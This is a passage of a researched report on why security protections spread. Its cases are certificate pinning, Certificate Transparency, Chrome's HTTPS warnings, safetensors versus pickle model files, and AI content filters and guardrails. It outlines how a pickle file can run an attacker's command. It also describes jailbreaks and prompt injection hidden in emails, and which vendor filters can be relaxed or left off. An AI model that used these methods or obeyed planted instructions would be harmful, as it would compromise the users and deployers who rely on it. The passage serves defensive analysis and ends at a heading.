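HTTP public key pinning let any site use the same defence. A site sent an extra line with its pages, listing the fingerprints of certain keys and a length of time. The browser stored the list, and for that period it rejected any connection to the site whose certificates didn't include one of those keys. A false certificate from a hacked authority would fail at once, even if nobody had discovered the break-in. Only visitors whose browsers had not yet stored the list remained exposed.

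Suppose a shop pins its keys for 60 days, about the period the standard suggested. On the tenth day a disk failure destroys the shop's key, and the backup is unreadable. The shop can get a new, valid certificate that afternoon, but the browser of a customer who visited that morning will reject the shop until day 70. The shop can't send a correction, because the browser breaks off the connection before it accepts new instructions. The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017) names the technology's two dangers as accidental lockouts like this one and abuse. An attacker who controlled a site for an hour could pin their own key, and visitors would stay locked out after the owner had recovered the site. Browser support for pinning therefore created a risk even for operators who had never used it.

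A sensible operator might decline pinning, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. If a small shop has a one-in-a-million chance each year of facing a false certificate, which would cost it €1 million, pinning is worth about €1 a year. If pinning also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of locking out the shop's customers, and a lockout costs €50,000, the expected cost is €50 a year. A large email provider that governments want to spy on faces a far higher chance of attack and has staff who can look after keys, so for it the benefit might far exceed the risk. The friction here is mostly the small chance of a disaster, which wouldn't show up in a test of speed or false positives.

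Surveys in 2016 and 2017 found pinning on well under 1 percent of secure sites. In October 2017, *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) set out Chrome's plan to drop it. Chrome 72 removed the feature in early 2019, and Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* cites very low adoption and the risks of lockout and hostile pinning. In November 2019, *intent to unship* (Keeler, 2019) announced that Firefox would also remove it.

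The low uptake doesn't show how many operators rejected pinning because of the danger. Many had presumably never heard of it, or didn't think anyone would forge their certificate. But the browser makers understood the technology well and judged it too risky to keep. Palmer's plan did leave Chrome's built-in pins in place for longer, so a few sites kept the strong protection after the public version ended. Google managed those sites' pins itself and could correct them with a browser update.

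### Certificate Transparency: moving the work to the issuers

Certificate Transparency makes certificates public, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad one. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority submits it to logs that anyone can search and nobody can quietly delete entries from. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the authority normally puts inside the certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without these receipts. A bank can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered, or pay a service to do so.

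Certificate logging is weaker than pinning because an attack can succeed for hours or days before anyone spots the log entry, and for a small site perhaps nobody is looking. But the site operator has nothing to install and no key to lose. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67*, which told developers to stop using pinning, recommended an interim setting based on the logs. It called this option safer because operators could recover from their mistakes and because several certificate authorities already supported it.

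Browser makers then made receipts mandatory. Chrome required them for every public certificate issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple set a similar rule that October. An authority can't sell certificates that Chrome rejects, so the authorities did the engineering, and each site got the protection the next time it renewed its certificate. The rule applied only to new certificates, so it broke no existing site on the day it took effect.

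Detection after the event is useful only if somebody can then act quickly, and an incident in October 2026 tested this. A researcher discovered that eight signing keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra were poorly randomised. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that anyone could therefore forge a certificate for any website. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to update or restart the browser. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

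If a site had pinned another authority's key, its returning visitors would have been protected before anyone found the flaw. The central block came later but covered every site, including those whose owners didn't know about eMudhra. It did less for software other than browsers, since Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) notes that many other programs don't check the block lists and need their own updates. The fix for Node.js, which runs a lot of server software, was still pending on 20 October.

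Browser makers continue to put new duties on certificate issuers. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop accepting issuers that sign with one common type of key. The change is part of an accelerated move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. This time some site operators will have to act too, because their visitors will see a full-page warning if they don't replace an affected certificate. Operators with automatic renewal should have less to do.

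| | HTTPS with Let's Encrypt | Public key pinning | Certificate Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the site operator | Install a program once, or nothing if the host does it | Choose keys, guard backups, plan every change of key | None |
| Likely result of a serious mistake | Browser warnings until someone fixes the certificate | Returning visitors locked out for weeks | The authority issues a new certificate |
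| Effect on a false certificate | None | Browser blocks it at once, once it has stored the pins | Owner or researcher can find it and report it |
| Uptake | About 95 to 99 percent of Chrome page loads | Well under 1 percent of secure sites | Practically all new public certificates |

### What the first adopter gains

The first section of this reference treated *b*, the value of a protection to the deployer, as a fixed amount. For many internet protections, *b* depends on how many others have adopted the protection. Ozment and Schechter write the benefit as *B*(*x*), where *x* is the share of users who already have the protection, and assume that each user waits until *B*(*x*) exceeds the cost *c*. Adoption can then stay at zero even for a protection that would leave everybody better off, because nobody gains by going first. They call this the bootstrapping problem.

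One formula they use for the benefit is

*B*(*x*) = ln(1 + (*e*^*M* − 1)*x*)

where *M* is the benefit when everyone has adopted. Setting *B*(*x*) equal to *c* gives the tipping point, the share beyond which adoption continues without help:

*x** = (*e*^*c* − 1) / (*e*^*M* − 1)

With *M* = 3 and *c* = 1, the tipping point is about 9 percent. Halving the cost to 0.5 lowers it to 3.4 percent, so in this model the share of early adopters needed falls proportionally more than the cost. The curve for how benefits grow is an assumption that nobody fitted to the web, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers.

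Sites that adopted HTTPS early did not get its full benefit, because a browser that receives an unencrypted page generally cannot tell whether the site lacks encryption or an attacker has removed it. Accepting such pages lets attackers bypass the protection, but rejecting them would cut the user off from every site that hasn't adopted HTTPS, which in 2006 was most of the web.

Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to get a protection adopted: require everyone to adopt it, require only some to, bundle it with something people want, start inside one organisation, agree to adopt it together, or subsidise its cost. The card companies required merchants to adopt HTTPS, but that didn't get it past the tipping point. Let's Encrypt in effect subsidised it for everyone. Browser makers added bundling by supporting HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections.

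Thaler and Aboba (2008) reached a similar view from eight case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a document for the engineers who write internet standards. The factors that mattered most to a protocol's initial success were meeting a real need, so that benefits exceeded costs, and *incremental deployability*, which means that early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet hasn't changed. It helps if a single team can install the protocol without waiting for others, and if the organisations that do the work are the ones that benefit. Good technical design, they write, "has minimal impact on initial success compared with other factors". They picked the cases to illustrate their conclusions, which therefore rest on the judgement of experienced engineers rather than on a test.

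Neither pinning nor Certificate Transparency fits that advice well. Pinning was incrementally deployable, since a single site could adopt it alone and immediately protect returning visitors who used a supporting browser. But it failed because, for most sites, the possible disaster outweighed the benefit. Certificate Transparency offered its first adopters very little. While only some authorities used the logs, browsers couldn't reject a certificate for lacking a receipt, because it might be a forgery or might come from an authority that hadn't joined. Certificate Transparency still succeeded because browser makers could impose it on companies that depended on them. Deploying it in steps helped, but the steps applied to successive batches of new certificates and didn't rely on volunteers.

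Someone who wants to spread an AI mitigation this way would need to find a similar position in the supply chain. A platform that hosts models has some of the same power over the people who upload them, though probably less than Chrome has over a certificate authority.

### Warning by default in 2026

The share of encrypted page loads in Chrome stopped rising much after about 2020. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) examined the loads that were still unencrypted. By far the largest part went to private addresses, such as the page for configuring a home router. A certificate authority can't issue an ordinary certificate for 192.168.0.1, because countless routers use that address and nobody owns it. Excluding private addresses raised the encrypted share from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows. Difficulty was still the obstacle on private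 networks, but many of the organisations behind the remaining public traffic faced no great difficulty and hadn't given encryption any attention. Some used HTTP only for an instant redirect to their encrypted site. Visitors never saw the redirect, but an attacker could still hijack it.

Chrome's "Not Secure" label did little about this. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) points out that people overlook the label, that it can't appear during a quick redirect, and that it comes after the data has been exposed. Since 2022, Chrome had offered a stronger setting that tries HTTPS first and asks permission before opening an unencrypted site, but users had to turn it on.

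Google planned to make that setting the default in stages, and first tried to reduce the friction for users. It introduced a version that ignores private addresses and tested it as the default for a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. Google planned to start in April 2026 with the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection, and to include everyone in October.

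On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio and colleagues announced that Google had turned the warning on by default for all users, as planned. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome asks for permission the first time someone visits an unencrypted site and doesn't ask again unless at least two weeks pass without a visit. In early data, nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and fewer than 1 percent saw three or more. Google says no other browser had yet made such a warning the default for everyone.

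A warning like this would have appeared too often for people to tolerate in 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted. Cheap certificates and other changes since then have made it tolerable. The warning also gives operators of the remaining unencrypted sites a reason to switch, because their visitors now have to click past it. People can still continue to the site or turn the setting off. The early figures measure how often Chrome interrupts people, so they are good evidence that the warning causes little friction. They don't measure how many people turn back when they see it, which also affects how much protection it provides.

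## Safer model files: faster loading, automatic conversion and a default that broke things

A business that downloads a free AI model has to open a file that a stranger made. If the file is in pickle, a common format, opening it can run a program hidden inside. Since September 2022, publishers have had a safer alternative, safetensors, which also loads faster. How well people are protected depends on two kinds of deployer: publishers, who choose the file format, and maintainers of the software that opens models, who choose what it accepts.

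Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, is the largest for sharing models. The Hub hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of how different programs read pickle files. Each model has its own repository, a folder with its files and a record of every change to them.

### How a model file can run an attacker's code

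A trained model consists mostly of numbers, its weights, arranged in blocks called tensors. Pickle is the tool that comes with Python, the main programming language for AI, for saving such things to a file. It writes down instructions for rebuilding what the developer saved, and Python carries them out when somebody opens the file. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating an empty list or adding a number to it. But one kind fetches any function on the computer by name, and another calls that function with whatever inputs the file supplies. Honest models need both to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use them like this:

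1. Fetch `system`, a function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. Supply a command, for example one that deletes every file on the machine.
3. Call the function, which runs the command.
4. Continue with the model's ordinary instructions. If the command was something quieter than deleting files, the model then works normally and the victim notices nothing.

People have known about this since at least 2011 (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). The attack is also easy. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, planted a harmless test command in 8,058 popular model files in the pickle-based format of PyTorch, a leading toolkit for building models. The command ran in 7,646 of them (95 percent), and most failures were due to missing software. Real attacks seem much rarer. The same researchers traced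 what 12,973 model files did when opened and found 14 malicious ones. Nine gave an outsider remote control of the machine, and some of the others looked like experiments.

A malicious model file harms whoever opens it, so an honest publisher gains little directly from using a safer format. In the first section's notation, the security part of *b* is close to zero for the publisher.

### A format that holds only numbers

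A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values. The file contains no instructions to execute, so it can't carry the kind of attack described above. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has also been through independent security audits.

The same layout makes loading faster. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that because the header gives the exact position of every tensor, a program can load only the ones it needs. It can also map the file into memory without first copying it. This gives publishers and users a reason to prefer safetensors even if they never think about attacks.

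At least one user saw it that way. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer who recommended the format to someone on the Hub less as a precaution than because "Safetensors are loaded much faster into WebUI", a program for running models from a browser. One comment doesn't show what most developers care about, and others in the same study discussed the danger of pickle. Speed also can't persuade people who don't know about it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some resistance to safetensors comes from assumptions that it performs poorly, although it loads at least as fast as the alternatives.

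Safetensors is safe because it can't store a model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together), the state of a half-finished training run or custom objects, and some developers need to store these things. The missing architecture hardly matters for a standard design, because the loading software already includes it. But a publisher with a new design has to supply separate Python code, and the user has to agree to run it, so someone who downloads a safetensors model may still run a stranger's program. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hub repositories, or 1.7 percent. The number of new repositories with such code grew from a few dozen a month at most in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

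### The tool that offered to convert old models

Hugging Face built a tool to convert pickle files that publishers had already uploaded. Anyone can enter the address of a public model's repository, and the tool makes a safetensors copy and sends the owner a *pull request*, a proposed change that the owner can accept, reject or ignore. An owner may therefore get a proposal without having asked for one.

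To find out how existing projects had responded to the new format, Casey and colleagues listed the Hub's 996,939 model repositories in August 2024. They kept those that were older than safetensors, had changed during 2024 and contained a saved model, which left 1,032 to examine. In these repositories, 418 changes had added a safetensors file. In 95.7 percent of those changes, the owner had accepted the tool's proposal rather than doing the conversion themselves.

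The researchers also collected 43,596 of the tool's proposals from across the Hub. Owners had accepted only 13.9 percent of them, and 83.5 percent were still open. Almost everyone who converted an old model used the tool, but most owners who received a proposal did nothing, which left their models in pickle format. Microsoft's sign-in protection, by contrast, stayed on unless an organisation opted out, and only about 1 percent did.

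It is unclear why so many proposals stayed open. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers either didn't trust the tool or didn't want to use it. They read the 27 proposals that had at least two comments from people, and found that owners wanted to check the new file before accepting it. Some had good reason, because their converted models crashed on loading, performed worse or gave the original model's answers instead of the refined version's. But 27 discussions are a poor guide to more than 40,000 proposals, most of which may have received no response. Some owners may simply have abandoned their models, like a student who uploaded a class project in 2021 and never came back.

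Acceptance rose from 12.7 percent for proposals made in 2023 to 30.6 percent for those made in 2024. Requests from Hugging Face staff were accepted 93 percent of the time. Staff presumably picked repositories that they ran themselves or whose owners they knew, so personal requests to strangers might not work as well.

Going by the percentages in the study of older repositories, about 400 of the 1,032, or 39 percent, had converted. That is probably too high for old models in general, because the sample included only repositories that had changed in 2024. Accepting a conversion counts as a change, so an abandoned project could enter the sample only because its owner had accepted one. The tool made 131 of the conversions on a single day, 27 March 2024, which Casey and colleagues suspect is linked to an updated version of the tool. A month earlier, security researchers had shown that an attacker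 could hijack the conversion service, which had to open the pickle files it was converting.

Of the owners who converted, 98.7 percent also kept the old pickle file. Keeping it has almost no downside for them and avoids breaking programs that still look for it. But a user whose program opens the pickle file gets no benefit from the safe copy. Microsoft blocked old sign-in methods for a similar reason.

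### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but limited what it could do. In 2022 they added an optional restricted loader, which still follows a file's instructions but allows only a short approved list of functions, enough to rebuild ordinary weights. If a file calls for anything else, it won't load.

In November 2024 PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, announced that restricted loading would be the default from version 2.6. PyTorch had been warning of the change since version 2.4. The notice calls ordinary pickle loading inherently unsafe and cites an attack by a ByteDance intern on large computing clusters. Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025, according to Weekly Project News, a newsletter. In the release announcement, PyTorch described the new default as an important security improvement that would break backward compatibility, meaning some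 programs would stop working after an upgrade.

Many popular models were still in pickle at that point. Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hub repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Of these, 44.9 percent contained pickle models and 21 percent had only pickle models. The pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and some held models published by large companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft.

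To see how many models the new default would reject, Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 of the 1,500 most downloaded pickle-only repositories. They listed the functions that each model calls and compared them with PyTorch's approved list. In 219 repositories, or 15.4 percent, at least one model needed a function that wasn't on the list. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Many of the missing functions belonged to respected libraries such as NumPy, which most Python programmers use for numerical work.

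If the less popular pickle-only repositories are similar, the share of all popular repositories with a model that fails under the new default and no safer copy is roughly

0.21 × 0.154 ≈ 0.03

or 3 percent. For most users, then, the default added protection at no visible cost. For the rest, a model that had worked the day before no longer opened.

A user in that position can add particular functions to the approved list, which keeps most of the protection but requires judging which functions are safe. It is simpler to turn restricted loading off, as the maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, did in the library's own loading function. One flair model, which picks out names of people and places in English text, has had more than a million downloads. Anyone who opens it as its instructions recommend gets unrestricted loading, probably without knowing it.

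The maintainers' decision was understandable. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users, who notice immediately when a model won't load but may never encounter a malicious one. The researchers checked the operations of the model in this case by hand and found it harmless. But flair's users lost the protection for every file they open through that function, including any that an attacker has tampered with.

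The restricted loader also had a security flaw, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.6. Users on the PyTorch developer forum have since discussed how to apply the fix to an older version, presumably because upgrading was difficult for them.

Toolkits other than PyTorch have similar flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six weaknesses in tools that are presented as secure but still let people share a complete model, including its architecture. Each weakness let an attacker run code, and some were in the "safe mode" of the Keras toolkit. The paper's survey of practitioners found that such labels made people trust the settings too much. Deployers who believe a setting is safe may also become less careful about where files come from, which would cancel part of the gain.

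### PickleBall: an approved list for each library

PyTorch's single list has to serve every library, so it is too short for flair and others. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to draw up a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find what kinds of object its models contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. When somebody opens a model, PickleBall allows only those functions. It replaces the standard pickle software, so programmers can keep most of their existing code.

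The researchers tested it on 252 harmless models from the Hub and 84 malicious ones, some of which were artificial. The results were:

- Compatibility: PickleBall opened 79.8 percent of the harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader opened 22 percent fewer.
- Protection: it blocked all 84 malicious models.
- Running cost: it added about 2.6 percent to loading time.

Only the test on the same 252 models compares the loaders fairly. PyTorch's loader had a higher figure in the earlier survey, where it could handle all the models in about 85 percent of repositories, but that survey used a different set of models. Despite the perfect score on protection, Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to assemble an attack from functions that a library legitimately needs.

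PickleBall adds negligible overhead, but a deployer would care more that it fails to open one harmless model in five. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that 36 of the 51 failures were YOLO models, a popular family for recognising objects in images. The test included 51 YOLO models in all, so PickleBall failed on 71 percent of them, compared with 15 of the 201 other models, or about 7 percent. A company that works with text might accept the lower rate, but one that uses YOLO to count cars in traffic footage would have to switch PickleBall off right away. The average success rate of 79.8 percent is therefore a poor guide for either company.

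Hugging Face uses a less intrusive method, which is to scan pickle files, label them and leave the decision to the user. This breaks nothing, but the labels are useful only if they pick out the dangerous files. Qin and colleagues found that, of 8,859 recent pickle files with a scan result, the Hub marked 21 as unsafe and 2,998, about a third, with "caution". People who see a warning on every third file will probably stop reading the warnings. In the researchers' own tests, PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25 percent of 706 harmless models. Their new scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses a function as well as which function it is. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. That would remove most of the false positives, though users would still have to act on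 the warnings.

### Why the counts of safe files disagree

Published estimates of how many models use safetensors differ widely. Siddiq and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that only 6.6 percent of models used it. Almost two years earlier, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories and found that 9,368 of the 22,834 model files, or 41 percent, were already safetensors.

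Siddiq and colleagues took the 6.6 percent figure from an earlier study of 1.86 million models on the Hub, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). The figure appears in one sentence of an appendix and refers to models "released with weights". It seems to come from the labels that the Hub attaches to models, not from an inspection of the files, so it could be an undercount.

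A count of all models also gives a famous model the same weight as a forgotten experiment, and the Hub has far more forgotten experiments. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2.67 million repositories in February 2026. Of the 1.94 million that were at least six months old, half were smaller than 300 megabytes, often because they contained no model. Only 7 percent of the larger half had two or more likes. Within that small group, safetensors was only slightly more common among the most downloaded models. Popularity therefore explains part of the gap between 6.6 and 41 percent, but perhaps not all of it.

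GGUF, a 2023 format that many people use to run language models on their own computers, also stores data without instructions, so a low figure for safetensors doesn't mean that all other model files use pickle.

Download figures can mislead in the opposite direction. *PickleFuzzer* cites a finding by Kellas and colleagues that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Their breakdown shows that about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion went to repositories that also offered safetensors, and the figures don't show which file people opened. Only the remaining 400 million or so went to repositories that offered only pickle. The number of repositories in the study also grew about sevenfold over the period, so part of the rise reflects the growth of the Hub.

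In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle models in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli | March 2024 | Model files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories | 41% safetensors |
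| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | All repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% contain pickle, 21% only pickle |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | All models released with weights, popular or not | 6.6% safetensors |
| Qin and colleagues | July 2025 to June 2026 | New repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% contain pickle |

Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, whatever its age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the fall from 44.9 to 9.3 percent doesn't mean that publishers removed four-fifths of their pickle files in a year. Kellas and colleagues also relied on file extensions alone. Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files as well, but this excluded only about 6 percent of the files they had suspected, so it can't account for much of the gap. Publishers of popular new models have mostly stopped using pickle, but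 many older models that people still download have kept it. Zhu and colleagues note that leading open language models now commonly come in safetensors.

The default is a more likely explanation for this split than speed alone, because old models would also load faster in safetensors. Hugging Face made safetensors its standard format in 2023, so the publisher of a new model can get it without making a decision, while the owner of an old one has to accept a conversion. New models also tend to be larger, which makes fast loading more valuable, and their publishers are still paying attention to them. The counts can't separate these influences. A better test would be for Hugging Face to pick old repositories at random, convert them automatically after a month's notice unless the owner objected, and compare them with repositories that received only the usual proposal.

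## Content filters and guardrails that deployers can leave off

A business that builds a chatbot on a commercial AI model gets some protection automatically, because the developer trained the model to refuse many dangerous requests. Content filters add a second layer of protection with separate classifiers that check what users type and what the model replies, and block whatever they rate as harmful. Google and Microsoft both supply filters with the models they rent out. Google now leaves most of its filters off by default, while Microsoft leaves its filters on and restricts who may turn them off.

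Builders can also install free guardrails, and those who run a model on their own machines have no vendor's filter to fall back on. Nobody sets a default for these guardrails. The evidence on who uses them comes mostly from company documentation, programmers' code and interviews with practitioners.

### Google's filters

Developers use Gemini, Google's family of models, by sending requests from their own software to Google's servers. Five adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. Each filter rates the probability that a message is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the level at which the filter starts blocking.

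By default, the filters on Google's older models blocked content rated medium or higher. By November 2025, Google had changed the default for its newer stable models to block nothing. Google's *Safety settings* documentation, as of October 2026, lists all five filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. A developer who wants a filter has to add a setting for that category to the program.

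Google says it leaves the filters off by default because of "the model's inherent safety" and because the model's default behaviour covers most use cases. It had earlier described the opposite default, blocking at medium, as designed to work for most use cases. Both statements could be true if newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Relying on the model's training instead of a filter would also spare deployers setup work and a second source of false positives. But the documentation doesn't compare how often Gemini produces harmful content with the filters on and off. In its guide for app developers, *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google acknowledges that its models can still generate harmful responses, "especially when they're explicitly prompted".

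Turning a filter off also removes information, because Google stops returning its ratings. Under a similar setting, "block none", every message gets through but Google still returns them. A travel agency could run its chatbot that way for a month, count the messages that a filter would have stopped, and read a few dozen of them before deciding whether to use one. Microsoft's engineers used sign-in records similarly when they phased out old sign-in methods. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the version for cloud customers, in which only some users can choose "block none" but "off" is the default for everyone.

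Some developers may not know which default they have. In November 2025, a page of Google's documentation stated that the default settings block content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, but further down it stated that newer stable models block nothing by default. Google's cloud documentation contained a similar contradiction in July 2026. The outdated lines are probably left over from older versions, but a developer who read only those would believe that a filter was running.

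No customer can turn off a narrower set of protections. The guide for app builders lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms that Gemini always guards against. Google describes two fixed filters individually, which cover child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers. The protections against cyberattacks and weapons presumably depend more on how Google trained the models.

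### Microsoft's filters

Microsoft's Azure platform rents out models from OpenAI and others. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default filters as of December 2025 check both prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and block anything of medium or high severity. Google's basic developer service instead filters content by how likely it is to be unsafe. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second more violent.

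Microsoft classes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium-severity violence even when the writer doesn't endorse them, so a school that builds a history tutor on Azure could find the default filter blocking its lessons. The filters also slow responses. Microsoft estimates that each point at which a guardrail checks the traffic adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both the prompt and the reply would add about 100 to 200 milliseconds.

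How hard it is to weaken the protection depends on how far the customer wants to go:

- Any customer can relax a harm filter so that it blocks only high-severity content. An administrator creates a new guardrail, because nobody can edit Microsoft's default one, overrides the relevant control, confirms the change and assigns the guardrail to a model.
- Any customer can turn off the shield against jailbreaks, which is on by default.
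- Turning a harm filter off altogether, or having it label content without blocking it, requires Microsoft's approval.

In December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for that approval, and Microsoft said that customers could not become managed at the time. By June 2026, Microsoft was accepting requests from customers with a Microsoft account team and from those in an eligible programme. A small firm that signed up online would not normally have an account team.

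At least one customer has run into this rule. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, nonplasmic (2025) complained of constant problems with overly strict filters and reported that Microsoft had rejected a request to remove them. This is a single anecdote, and nonplasmic didn't mention whether they had tried the looser setting first. A customer whose request is rejected can still, in a few minutes, set every harm filter to block only high-severity content. The filters would then allow a remark that old people belong in nursing homes and shouldn't be hired, which Microsoft gives as an example of medium-severity hate.

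Microsoft also gives customers a reason to keep some filters on. It promises to defend them against certain copyright claims over what the models produce, but for some uses only if they keep particular filters on, including those that detect copyrighted text and code. Even a deployer who doesn't care whether a chatbot reproduces song lyrics may want this legal protection. In the notation of the first section, the promise raises *b* without changing the filter.

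Microsoft's shield against indirect attacks is off by default. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will later read, for example a line in an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's other messages. To use the shield, developers have to mark every outside document with special tags, and Microsoft strongly recommends converting the text to a safe format first. This takes more work than changing a setting, which may be part of why Microsoft leaves the shield off.

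| | Gemini 2.5 and later | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content and similar harms | Off | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Jailbreak filter | Off | On |
| Who can weaken the harm filters | Any developer | Any customer, down to blocking only high severity |
| Who can turn them off | Already off | Approved customers only |
| What stays on for everyone | Protections against child exploitation and a few other severe harms | No filter in the four harm categories, since approved customers can remove them all |

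### A fixed core and an optional outer layer

Google lets each deployer adjust most of its filters but keeps a small core that nobody can switch off. This arrangement appeals largely because filters differ in their friction and benefits. Hardly any honest business loses customers when a filter blocks child abuse material, so *c* is close to zero for nearly everyone, while the harm to others, *e*, is enormous. Letting deployers turn this filter off would mainly help the few who wanted it gone.

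Filters for violent content interfere with some products more than others. Google gives the example of a game studio, which may reasonably accept dialogue that a filter rates as dangerous. An app that helps children with homework doesn't need such dialogue. A single compulsory threshold would either spoil the game or leave the children with too little protection, and the deployer usually knows better than Google which product it is building.

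This reasoning is weaker for harms that don't affect the deployer. If a homework app shows children gore, their parents will complain to its deployer, but a chatbot that writes abusive messages mostly hurts the people who receive them. Google's optional layer covers harassment and hate speech, so deployers with little reason of their own to use those filters can leave them off. Microsoft's approval rule partly addresses this, because customers can tune a filter to their product but most can't remove it.

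Neither company's documentation reports how many customers change these settings. For sign-in security, Microsoft at least published an early count of organisations that opted out. The equivalent here would be the share of requests that pass through an active filter, broken down by threshold. Google is particularly well placed to measure the effect of the default. It could take customers who moved from an older Gemini model to a newer one and never specified safety settings in their code, and compare them with customers who had set a threshold explicitly. If most of the first group added no filter after the move, that would show how much protection had depended on the default.

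### Free guardrails and what it takes to install one

Meta's free Llama Guard labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe, with a code for the type of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also free and released in October 2025, uses a policy the deployer writes in ordinary language instead of a fixed list of harms. The model reasons about whether each message breaks the policy. A travel agency could forbid help with forged visas by adding a sentence to its policy, without training anything.

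Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a programmable layer between the user and the model. The deployer writes rules for what should happen when a message arrives, when the system looks up a document, when it is about to take an action and when it replies. A rule can call another tool, such as Llama Guard, to run a check.

A customer of Google's can turn on a filter with a few lines of code. The travel agency's programmer, who wants to put Llama Guard in front of a downloaded model, has more to do:

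1. Accept Meta's licence and download the filter, which is itself a language model.
2. Find a machine that can run it, or pay a hosting company. (The computing cost of such classifiers is a subject for a later section.)
3. Change the chatbot's code so that every message goes through the filter before it reaches the model, and every reply before it reaches the customer.
4. Decide what the customer sees when the filter objects.
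5. Test the filter on real conversations, in every language the customers use, and adjust it.
6. Test again whenever the filter or the main model changes.

NeMo Guardrails supplies ready-made code for the third step, but the programmer has to learn how to configure it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, somebody has to write the policy, and an agency that has never thought about scam messages may not know what to put in it.

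The fourth step, handling blocked messages, takes work even with a vendor's filter. When one of Google's filters blocks a message, the app receives an error or an empty reply. Google tells developers to display a friendly explanation and never let the app crash or show a blank screen. If a deployer skips this work, the filter will look like a fault in the product.

### What download counts leave out

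Hugging Face displays a monthly download count for each model, and software registries publish similar counts for packages such as NeMo Guardrails, but these counts don't reliably measure uptake. A company whose automated tests download a fresh copy of a guardrail 100 times a day adds about 3,000 downloads a month, even if it never puts the guardrail into a product. Another company that downloaded the guardrail once last year and now screens a million conversations a day with it adds nothing to this month's count. The counts also include downloads by researchers who want to attack the guardrail.

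Download counts also can't be converted into an adoption rate, because nobody keeps a list of the deployers who could have used the guardrail. The counts don't show whether a product acts on the guardrail's verdicts or only records them. They are better for showing whether interest in a tool is rising, as long as the same automated systems aren't driving the increase.

A few deployers are publicly known to use these guardrails. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, screens the models behind its AI agents with Purple Llama, Meta's collection of tools that includes Llama Guard. These cases are too few to show how common such use is.

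### What agent products document

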